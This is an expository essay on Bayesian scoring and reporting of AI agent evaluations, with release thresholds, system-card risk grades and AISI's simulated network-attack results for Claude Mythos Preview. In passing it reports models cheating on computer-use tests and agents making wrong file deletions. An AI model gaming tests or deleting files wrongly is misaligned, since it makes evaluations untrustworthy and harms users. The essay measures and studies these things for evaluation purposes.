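The comparison needs a score that uses the stated probability, because a forecast of 83% isn't simply right or wrong. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of what happened. The Brier score, which Ergun and colleagues used, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better for both. The table shows the scores of three forecasts that the file-handling agent, after 20 clean runs, will make at least one wrong deletion in its next 100 uses.

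| Forecast | Log score if a deletion happens | Log score if none happens | Brier score if a deletion happens | Brier score if none happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all rates: 83% | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Plugging in the mode: 0% | Infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plugging in the mean: 99% | 0.01 | 4.65 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Plugging in the mode amounts to forecasting that a deletion is impossible, so a single deletion makes the average log penalty infinite, however good the later forecasts are. But if all 100 uses are clean, the same forecast scores perfectly and averaging over the posterior does badly, so one agent's record isn't enough to decide which report is better.

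An evaluator could avoid the infinite penalty by replacing 0% with, say, 0.1%, which makes the penalty 6.9 if a deletion happens. But choosing 0.1% over 1% or 0.001% is a guess about how likely an unseen failure is, and using a prior makes that guess more explicit. The Brier score never exceeds 1, so it penalizes a wrong forecast of 0% less severely. But it barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, which is a drawback when failures are rare.

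Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty only by stating the probability they really believe. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

### What the theory guarantees

For an evaluator who believes the 83% forecast, the expected log penalty is 0.46 for averaging, 0.82 for plugging in the mean and infinite for plugging in the mode.

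According to *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007), Aitchison proved in 1975 that, for a given prior, the forecast that averages over the posterior has a better expected log score than any forecast from a single estimate. For pass-or-fail runs, *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the averaged forecast also has a better expected score than the forecast from the posterior mean under every strictly proper scoring rule. This advantage appears only when predicting two or more future runs, because the two forecasts are the same for one run.

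The advantage of averaging over the posterior can be very small. In an example by Polson and Zantedeschi, 2 of 5 runs have failed under a Jeffreys prior. Averaging gives a 37.5% chance that the next two runs are both clean, while plugging in the posterior mean gives 34.0%. The expected gain in log score from averaging is 0.0026 for the next two runs and about 0.021 for the next four. For the file-handling agent over 100 uses, the gain is 0.35.

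These proofs take the expectation under the forecaster's own model and prior. If real agents' failure rates don't follow that prior, the guarantee no longer holds. The next table gives the expected Brier score after 20 clean runs for agents with three different true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Averaging over all rates | Plugging in the mode | Plugging in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
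| 1% | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

Each forecast scores better in one row. If a developer makes only very safe agents, the mode scores best, and averaging with a uniform prior scores worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. The uniform prior causes this poor score. The optimist who expected one deletion in 1,000 runs also averages over a posterior, and the resulting forecast of 9% would score about 0.09 on the same agents. The comparison between the two reports therefore also depends on the choice of prior.

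Polson and Zantedeschi state that their result holds at every true failure rate, but they prove it only on average over the forecaster's own beliefs. A small example contradicts the stronger claim. Suppose an agent fails half the time, and an evaluator with a uniform prior runs it once and forecasts the next two results. The expected log penalty is 1.504 for plugging in the posterior mean and 1.517 for averaging over the posterior, so plugging in the mean predicts slightly better here.

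For some other kinds of data, averaging predicts better than the plug-in at every true value. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (2008) recounts Aitchison's proof of this for measurements with bell-curve errors of known size, where averaging uses a uniform prior and the plug-in uses the observed value. After one measurement, averaging has an expected log penalty 0.35 higher than that of someone who knows the true value, and the plug-in has one 0.50 higher. The plug-in does worse because, as Kuboki notes, it can seriously understate the spread of future data. After 20 measurements, though, the gaps are almost equal, at 0.0244 and 0.0250.

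The ranking also depends on the penalty. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) uses a reversed version of the log comparison, which averages over outcomes using the forecast's probabilities instead of the true ones. For bell-curve data, the best forecast under this penalty is a plug-in. The best forecast for the file-handling agent would also be a plug-in, with a rate of 2.7%. But an evaluator can't calculate the reversed penalty from held-back results, because it requires the true probabilities, so it is little help for checking forecasts against a record.

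### When the two forecasts converge

In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) give the best argument that the choice of report often doesn't matter. They raise the likelihood to a power τ, which controls how much the data count relative to the prior. A τ of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. With a very small τ, the forecast comes almost entirely from the prior, and with a very large one, it approaches the forecast made by plugging in the observed share. They prove that as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates around one value, the forecasts for all these settings become nearly identical.

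This convergence does not require the model to be right, so both reports can converge on the same wrong forecast.

McLatchie and colleagues also tested pass-or-fail data. They simulated results from a known success rate, fitted a Beta prior, varied τ from 0.01 to 100, and measured how far each forecast was from the true probabilities. Even with 100 results, the choice of τ still affected the forecast in some simulated samples. They warn against using the plug-in by default. If the true success rate θ is above one half, all n results can still be failures, with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. In that case the plug-in predicts that every future run will fail, which is the worst possible forecast, and any finite τ would have done better.

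That disaster is unlikely in their setting, since with a success rate of 60% it happens in about 1% of samples of five and almost never in samples of 20. With a file-handling agent, an all-clean record is common, but the plug-in can still be the closer forecast for a single run. If the true failure rate is 1%, the agent has an 82% chance of passing 20 tests. For the next run, the plug-in's forecast of zero is off by 1 percentage point, while the uniform prior's 4.5% is off by 3.5. Over the next 100 uses, however, the true chance of at least one deletion is 63%, so a forecast of zero is off by 63 points and the averaged forecast of 83% is off by 19.

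### Holding back results from the same test

An evaluator with no records from earlier models might use leave-one-out cross-validation on the current test, removing one run, forecasting it from the others, and repeating this for every run. For the agent with 20 clean runs, every removed run is clean, so the mode's penalty is zero. Averaging gives each removed run a 20/21 chance of being clean, so its penalty is 0.05 each time. After a clean record, the mode would always score better on this check, however dangerous the agent is.

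If the agent had failed once in 20 runs, the result would be reversed, and the mode's score would change from perfect to the worst possible. When the evaluator holds back the failure, the other 19 runs are all clean, so the mode predicts that a failure is impossible and receives an infinite penalty. Averaging receives a penalty of 0.25 per run.

McLatchie and colleagues found similar instability when they used this procedure to choose τ for small samples of bell-curve data. The chosen τ was usually at one of the extremes, which give either the prior alone or the plug-in. Small test sets can't reliably show which report to use, so the evaluator needs results from other agents or from later use.

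### A test on heart-attack patients

Medicine has enough recorded outcomes to test this properly. In *Progression to the mean*, Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a patient will die within 30 days of a heart attack. They used data from 40,830 patients in a clinical trial, of whom 2,851 died. They fitted a model to 250, 500 or 1,000 patients and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this 500 times for each sample size.

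The model combined seven facts about each patient, such as age and pulse, into a probability of death. The plug-in prediction used only the most probable weights for these facts. The other prediction, the posterior mean, averaged the patient's probability of death over all plausible weights, which generally moves it toward 50%. Both methods give each patient a single number, so the study does not test reports of a whole distribution.

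The main measure was net benefit, which gives credit for treating patients who would otherwise die and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatment. The treatment threshold sets the penalty. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 2%, the penalty for one unnecessary treatment is 1/49 of the credit for one correct treatment.

Averaging had the higher net benefit in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, although one of the differences was too small to distinguish from simulation noise. With 500 patients and a 2% threshold, the mean net benefit across four priors was 0.0303 with averaging and 0.0253 with the plug-in. Under the Jeffreys prior, the plug-in would have needed about 327 patients to match averaging with 250. The gains from averaging shrank as the sample size grew.

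The plug-in did better in some comparisons. With a flat prior and small samples, averaging had the larger mean squared error, which is the Brier score averaged over patients. In separate simulations with artificial data, averaging did slightly worse at the highest treatment threshold. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend against flat priors unless the sample is very large, and their results suggest that averaging can do worse than the plug-in when the prior is poor.

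One worked example uses 500 patients, 27 of whom died. The table gives the predicted risk of death for Sam, a 61-year-old man with no earlier heart attack.

| Method | Plug-in | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Jeffreys prior | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Prior that pulls the weights toward zero | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Ridge regression, a conventional method with a similar pull | 5.0% | – |

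A doctor who treats patients with a risk of 4% or more would treat Sam under some of these methods but not others. The lowest and highest predictions are both plug-ins. Averaging adds 0.4 percentage points in each row, while changing the prior moves the plug-in by up to 1.2 points. The 95% credible interval under the flat prior runs from 1.1% to 8.5%, so the data don't show whether Sam's risk reaches 4%.

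### What carries over to AI tests

The clinical results support averaging when data are scarce and someone has to make a yes-or-no decision about a single event. They also support checking the prior at least as carefully as the choice of report. But each patient has a separate risk and one outcome, so the study doesn't test what happens when many future uses share one unknown failure rate. The study also drew the patients for fitting and scoring from the same trial, while a company's tasks may differ from the evaluator's.

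Two studies of language models come close to comparing the two reports, but neither shows which one better predicts many future uses of one agent. Feng and colleagues' averaged forecast beat plugging in each observed rate, but they measured the error in one predicted share and did not score a probability distribution. Ergun and colleagues scored one outcome at a time, and for a single outcome the posterior mean and the full prediction are identical.

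A developer could run that comparison with a small archive. If the agents' failure rates are distributed as the uniform prior assumes, about 44 agents, each with 20 clean runs followed by 100 recorded uses, would be enough for averaging's expected lead in log score over plugging in the mean to be twice its standard deviation. If each agent instead had 2,000 clean runs, averaging would forecast a 4.8% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, and plugging in the mean would forecast 4.9%. The developer would then need more than half a million agents to tell the two methods apart.

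### Checking calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. An evaluator can check this by grouping similar forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. Suppose 50 agents each have a clean record over 20 runs. Averaging over the posterior predicts that five or six of them will make more than 10 wrong deletions in their next 100 uses, while using only the posterior mean predicts that probably none will. If six agents do make that many, the report based on the mean has badly understated the risk.

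An evaluator needs to score forecasts with a rule such as the log or Brier score, as well as check their calibration. Someone who gives every agent the average failure rate of all agents can be perfectly calibrated without helping anybody choose between a safe agent and a dangerous one. The log and Brier scores reward forecasts that separate the two.

Sadatsafavi and Riley found a trade-off between two kinds of calibration. Plug-in predictions from the flat prior got the total number of deaths about right but were too extreme for individual patients. Averaging over the posterior made the individual predictions less extreme but moved the predicted total away from the observed number, by about 5% in the artificial data with the fewest deaths. The total matters more to a company that only needs to know how many backup slots to buy.

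They also checked the full posterior distributions in the artificial data, where they knew each patient's true risk. The 95% credible intervals contained that risk between 92% and 96% of the time, depending on the prior and sample size. The true risk should also fall below the posterior median half the time. With a flat prior and the fewest deaths, it did so in only 41.5% of cases, so the posteriors were somewhat too low, which an evaluator who checks only the intervals could miss.

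Nobody knows the true failure rates of real agents, so the evaluator has to compare the predicted number of failures with the observed number. This requires some failures to occur.

### Rare and severe failures

Suppose an agent leaks a customer database once in 10,000 uses on average. One evaluator forecasts exactly that rate, and another forecasts one leak in 100,000 uses. The agent has an 82% chance of getting through 2,000 uses without a leak, which would give the second evaluator the better score, so the more accurate forecast will probably score worse.

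Separating the two forecasts by twice the standard deviation of the difference in their scores would take about 108,000 uses with the log score, or 11 expected leaks, and nearly 200,000 uses with the Brier score, or 20 expected leaks. A company would stop or repair the agent after the first database leak, so any later results would describe a different system.

Pooling records from many companies would cover more uses, but the scores would still depend on a few severe failures, which might share one cause. A developer can instead score both reports on milder failures that happen more often, such as deletions that a backup can reverse. As with partial pooling, those scores are useful evidence about severe failures only if mild and severe failures have similar causes.

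## Deciding on release and writing the report

The company still has to decide whether to use the file-handling agent. How much of the posterior it needs depends on how its losses grow with the number of wrong deletions.

### When one number is enough

Suppose each use of the agent saves $2 of staff time, and each wrong deletion costs $100 to put right. At a failure rate of θ, the company can expect its 5,000 uses a month to earn

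5,000 × (2 − 100θ) dollars

This is linear in θ, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same answer as plugging in the posterior mean. For 20 clean runs and a uniform prior, the mean is 1/22 and the expected loss is about $12,700 a month. The decision depends only on the posterior mean, and the company should use the agent only if that mean is below 2%, the ratio of $2 to $100. Plugging in the mode, which is zero, gives a profit of $10,000 a month, however much a deletion costs.

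The mean is not enough when losses don't add up in this way. Suppose a different agent has completed 2,000 runs without leaking a password, and a month of 5,000 uses is worth $80,000. A contract fines the company $100,000 for the first leak and nothing for later ones. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one leak that month is 71%, so the expected fine is about $71,000 and the company comes out ahead on average. If the company plugged in the mean leak rate instead, it would get a 92% chance and an expected fine of $92,000, and would turn the agent down.

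If the fine would bankrupt a company, the company would not accept a 71% chance of it in return for a good average. It would want a limit on the probability of a fine. A regulator may also prefer a limit, because it has to apply one rule to many companies.

### A limit on the failure rate

One such rule is to release the agent only if the probability that its failure rate exceeds 1% is below 5%. After n clean runs with a uniform prior, that probability is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. For 20 runs it is 0.99²¹, or 81%, and it first drops below 5% at 298 runs. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the exponent is n + 99, so 200 clean runs are enough.

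The table compares this rule with two simpler ones that set a limit on a single estimate.

| Release if | Clean runs needed, uniform prior | Clean runs needed, Beta(1, 99) | Total runs needed with one failure, uniform prior | Total runs needed with one failure, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mode is at most 1% | 1 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| The mean is at most 1% | 98 | 0 | 198 | 100 |
| The probability of a rate above 1% is below 5% | 298 | 200 | 472 | 374 |

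An agent passes a rule based on the mode after one clean run, or before any run if the prior peaks at zero. The rule based on the mean is stricter, but an agent that barely passes it with a clean record still has a 37% probability of a failure rate above 1%.

The strictest rule can also block the release of good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 298 runs. The developer could then continue to 472 runs, and the posterior would still be correct. But an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so an outside reviewer should know in advance that the developer may continue.

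The 5% in the rule implies a judgement about costs. Let R be the cost of releasing an agent whose rate is above 1%, divided by the cost of holding back one whose rate is below it. If p is the probability of a rate above 1%, releasing the agent has the lower expected cost when

p × R < 1 − p

which means p must be below 1/(1 + R). A limit of 5% therefore fits someone who thinks a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong delay. For a failure 999 times as bad, the limit would be 0.1%, and the developer would need 687 clean runs under the uniform prior.

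### Whether another test is worth its cost

More tests are worth paying for only if a possible result would change the decision. The company that gains $2 per use and loses $100 per deletion would reject the agent after 20 clean runs. If it knew the true failure rate, it would use the agent whenever the rate was below 2%. Averaged over the posterior from the uniform prior, that knowledge is worth $1,845 for a month of use, so no set of tests can be worth more. That amount would buy about 100 runs at the $18 per run that *AgentTime* paid.

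Real tests give less than perfect knowledge. Suppose the evaluator offers 60 more runs.

1. If all 60 are clean, the posterior mean falls to 1/82, and the company uses the agent for an expected profit of $3,902.
2. The predictive probability of 60 more clean runs is 21/81, or 26%.
3. If any run fails, the mean stays above 2% and the company turns the agent down, as it would have done anyway.

The runs are therefore worth 26% of $3,902, or about $1,012. They cost $1,080, so the company shouldn't buy them. But if the evaluator stops at the first failure, the expected number of runs is 29 and the expected cost is $517, so the runs are worth buying. They are clearly worth buying if the company plans to use the agent for a year, because the information is then worth 12 times as much and the runs cost the same.

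The value of a test also depends on the prior. The sceptic, who expected one deletion in 20 runs, would turn the agent down after the first 20 clean runs and pay up to $3,071 to learn the true rate. The optimist, who expected one in 1,000, would start using the agent at once and pay less than a cent. Someone who plugs in the mode would pay nothing, because they treat the rate as known to be zero. Experts who disagree about the prior will therefore also disagree about how much to spend on testing, and a developer with an optimistic prior can in good faith see no reason to test further.

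These calculations assume that the tests represent real use. The company gains nothing by repeating a test that both a steady agent and a split agent would pass.

### Who should set the limit

Test results can't determine the 1% or the 5% in a release rule. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid choosing such numbers. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the claim that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had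 asked themselves the question in those terms.

An evaluator who calls an agent "safe" makes the same kind of judgement, often without stating it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the required strength of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be, but drew the opposite conclusion about what scientists should do. In his example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The probability that the whole batch is clean might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. The hypothesis that the batch is clean is the same for both users, so no single verdict on it can be right for both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would still be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user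 decide.

Users of the file-handling agent can accept different failure rates. A company that backs up every hour might lose $10 per wrong deletion, so with a gain of $2 per use it should accept any mean failure rate below 20%. A law firm that keeps the only copy of a contract might lose $10,000, which lowers its limit to 0.02%. After 20 clean runs, the mean failure rate is 4.5%, which is low enough for the company but far too high for the law firm. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by a group of researchers to draft US guidance on testing language models, gives the similar example of an agent that is right 90% of the time, which may be suitable for working alongside a person but inadequate for working alone.

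Rudner had already answered the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that someone who reports that a hypothesis has probability p accepts the hypothesis that its probability is p, and so has still decided that the evidence for this is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he called Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his own view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it, though he thought that even then they would not save the idea that scientists accept hypotheses. In *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, a later review of the debate, Henschen also takes Jeffrey to reject Rudner's first premise, that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is the scientist's job.

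Rudner's answer applies to AI evaluation. An evaluator who forecasts an 83% chance of a deletion has accepted a uniform prior, a grader's labels, and the assumption that the company's folders resemble the test folders. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. An evaluator under pressure to release a model might make these choices differently from one who has just seen an accident.

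Still, the evaluator can leave many of these choices open. If the report gives the raw counts and the forecasts under two or three priors, readers can replace the evaluator's prior with another, which they can't do if it gives only a verdict of "safe". Rudner seems right that every report involves some acceptance, but that doesn't mean the evaluator should also make the release decision.

Jeffrey's division of labour works less well when the people who decide would not bear the losses. A law firm can weigh its own contracts against its own staff time, but if a model can break into computer networks, most of the losses fall on people who never chose to use it. Users deciding for themselves would ignore those losses. Somebody has to set one limit for everyone, and an evaluator's probabilities can't determine who should set it.

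### One distribution for several users

Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, proposes a report that keeps the distribution of harm and adds the preferences of the people affected. The proposal concerns language models whose behaviour depends on settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Long estimates a posterior for how harmful the answers are at every combination of prompt and settings. Each stakeholder, such as a content moderator or a group of users, then has three properties:

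- the prompts that this stakeholder is likely to send
- the settings that this stakeholder is likely to use
- a limit on the risk, or a preferred way of measuring it

Long measures risk in several ways because the average can hide rare but severe harm. One measure is the probability that harm exceeds a given level. Another, borrowed from finance, is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

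The same measure can describe the file-handling agent's next 100 uses. After 20 clean runs and with a uniform prior, the expected number of wrong deletions is 4.5, but the worst 5% of outcomes average about 19. Suppose one customer accepts at most 5 expected deletions, and another accepts an average of at most 10 in the worst 5% of outcomes. The evaluator can give both customers the same predictive distribution, and the first will accept the agent while the second will reject it. If the evaluator instead used only the mean failure rate, the worst 5% of outcomes would average only about 9, so both would accept.

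Long tried the method on artificial data with a known answer and on a language model given prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The language model's average toxicity was low at many settings, but CVaR rose sharply at some of them, so fewer settings counted as safe once the measure included the worst outcomes. Long also chose the tests adaptively, favouring settings where the estimate was uncertain or close to the limit. This cut test calls by 40% on the artificial data and by 30% on the language model. Choosing tests this way would make a further test less expensive for a company like the one above.

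Long simulated the stakeholders in these experiments, basing their sensitivities on public datasets of toxicity ratings. Long describes the simulation as a way to find contentious settings before asking real people, not as a substitute for asking them. The method's disagreement index, which is the variance between the stakeholders' expected harms, shows where a setting looks acceptable to some stakeholders and dangerous to others, but the developer must still decide whose limit applies.

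### What current reports contain

AI developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, when they release a model. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic rated one of the main risks, that the model itself might pursue harmful ends, in words rather than as a probability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives it "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes almost the same phrase from that model's card, "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from Claude Fable 5's "very low" rating and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

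A verbal grade is easy to read and avoids false precision about a risk that nobody can measure well. But the risk can rise from one model to the next without changing the grade, as the first two phrases suggest, and a customer can't tell by how much. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match a later section of the card. Without numbers, readers can't tell how large the correction was, or whether it would matter to a company with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

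System cards do give numbers for particular tests. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated in 3.8% of certain computer-use tests when its instructions discouraged cheating, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are observed rates, not forecasts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports results in different forms for different tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. It resamples the tasks and the runs 1,000 times and plots bands that hold the central 50% and 95% of the results. The best models succeeded on nearly all of the six longest tasks, so their bands extend very far upwards, which is the clean-record problem with successes instead of failures.

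For its two large attack simulations, AISI gives counts, such as 3 of 10 attempts. Its charts of partial progress also shade the range from the worst attempt to the best. That range can widen but not narrow as AISI adds attempts, whereas an interval for an average or a success rate normally narrows, so readers shouldn't confuse the two.

Developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters had 5 to 15 developers in mind. Developers who follow it must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each large-scale risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate", or a pair of phrases such as "unlikely" and "high". AI Frontiers' *How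 the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirements for modelling and estimating risk a major advance over current practice. A developer could still meet the requirement on format with a verbal grade much like Anthropic's.

The Code's rules for the release decision are more demanding. A developer must define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer then compares its estimates with these tiers. The developer must also add a safety margin for the assessment's uncertainty that takes into account factors such as the accuracy of similar past assessments. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must tell the EU's AI Office why they are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

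The Code does not fix the size of the margin, which can decide whether a model is released. Suppose the file-handling agent's developer sets a tier at a failure rate of 10%. After 20 clean runs, the posterior mean is 4.5%, below the tier, but the 95% quantile is 13.3%, above it. A developer who compares the mean with the tier and adds no margin would release the agent, while one who allows a margin by comparing the quantile instead would hold it back.

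The Princeton researchers ask the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for more detailed reports than any of these documents require. They want evaluators to publish the variation between repeated runs, the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, and not to present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably. In their own study of 14 models, with five runs per task, reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. Their evidence shows what accuracy scores leave out, but it doesn't include a test of whether readers make better decisions with this added information. A customer could also misread a predictive distribution, for example by planning for its most probable number of failures.

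### A model report on ten network attacks

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, are a convenient example for such a report. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version, or checkpoint, of the model finished it in 6 of 10. Other models have done better since, so these figures are useful mainly as an example of a small sample.

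The unwanted event here is a completed attack. The following report uses a uniform prior for each version's success rate.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Estimated success rate (posterior mean) | 33% | 58% |
| 95% credible interval | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |
| Probability that the rate is above 50% | 11% | 73% |
| Expected successes in ten more attempts | 3.3 | 5.8 |
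| Range with a 92% probability for ten more attempts | 1 to 7 | 3 to 9 |
| Chance of at least one success in ten more attempts | 94% | 99.7% |

A developer whose release rule depends on whether the model can finish the attack at all doesn't need most of this table, because three successes prove that it can. The distribution matters for rules about reliability, such as a tier for models that succeed more than half the time, and for anyone who wants to predict the next attempts.

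The forecast also shows how little ten attempts establish. The earlier version has a 14% chance of completing six or more of another ten attempts, as the newer version did. Using the observed rate of 30% instead would put that chance below 5%.

To find the probability that the newer version's success rate is higher, the evaluator could draw a rate from each posterior many times and count how often the newer version's rate is the higher one. With uniform priors there is also an exact answer. The two posteriors, Beta(4, 8) and Beta(7, 5), have the same distributions as the 4th smallest of 11 random numbers between 0 and 1 and the 7th smallest of another 11. The newer version has the higher rate if the 4th number in the first set comes before the 7th in the second. That happens when at least 4 of the 10 smallest numbers overall belong to the first set. Counting the ways for this not to happen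 gives

1 − 64,141/646,646 ≈ 90%

If AISI gave each version ten fresh attempts, the probability that the newer one would again complete more attacks would be lower, at 76%, because chance affects the new attempts too.

The 90% is based on the assumption that the two rates are unrelated and never exactly equal. But both versions come from the same model, and further training may have changed nothing that matters for this attack. In the last row of the next table, that possibility has a prior probability of 50%.

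| Prior | Mean rate, Claude Mythos Preview | Mean rate, newer checkpoint | Probability that the newer rate is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 58% | 90% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 32% | 59% | 91% |
| Beta(1, 9), expecting one success in ten | 20% | 35% | 87% |
| Even chance of equal rates, otherwise uniform | 39% | 52% | 48% |

The choice among the three priors for the individual rates makes little difference to the comparison, although the third lowers both estimates a good deal. The assumption about how the versions are related makes far more difference. Under the last prior, the results leave a 46% probability that the two rates are the same and about a 5% probability that the newer version's rate is lower. A headline saying that the newer version had doubled its success rate would describe the counts correctly but overstate what they show. This comparison leaves out AISI's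 other evidence of an improvement. The newer version completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had not been able to finish it.

The report should also list the assumptions that the ten attempts did not test:

- The network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.
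- AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The results measure what the model can do when directed, and not how often it would attack unasked.
- Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who spends more may succeed more often.
- All ten attempts were on the same simulated network, so the forecast covers only further attempts on that network.
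- The comparison takes for granted that AISI tested both versions under the same conditions.

Counting only completed attacks also discards information. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. An evaluator could use the steps to estimate where attempts usually fail. That estimate would be more useful to a defender than the success rate for deciding which part of the network to protect first.
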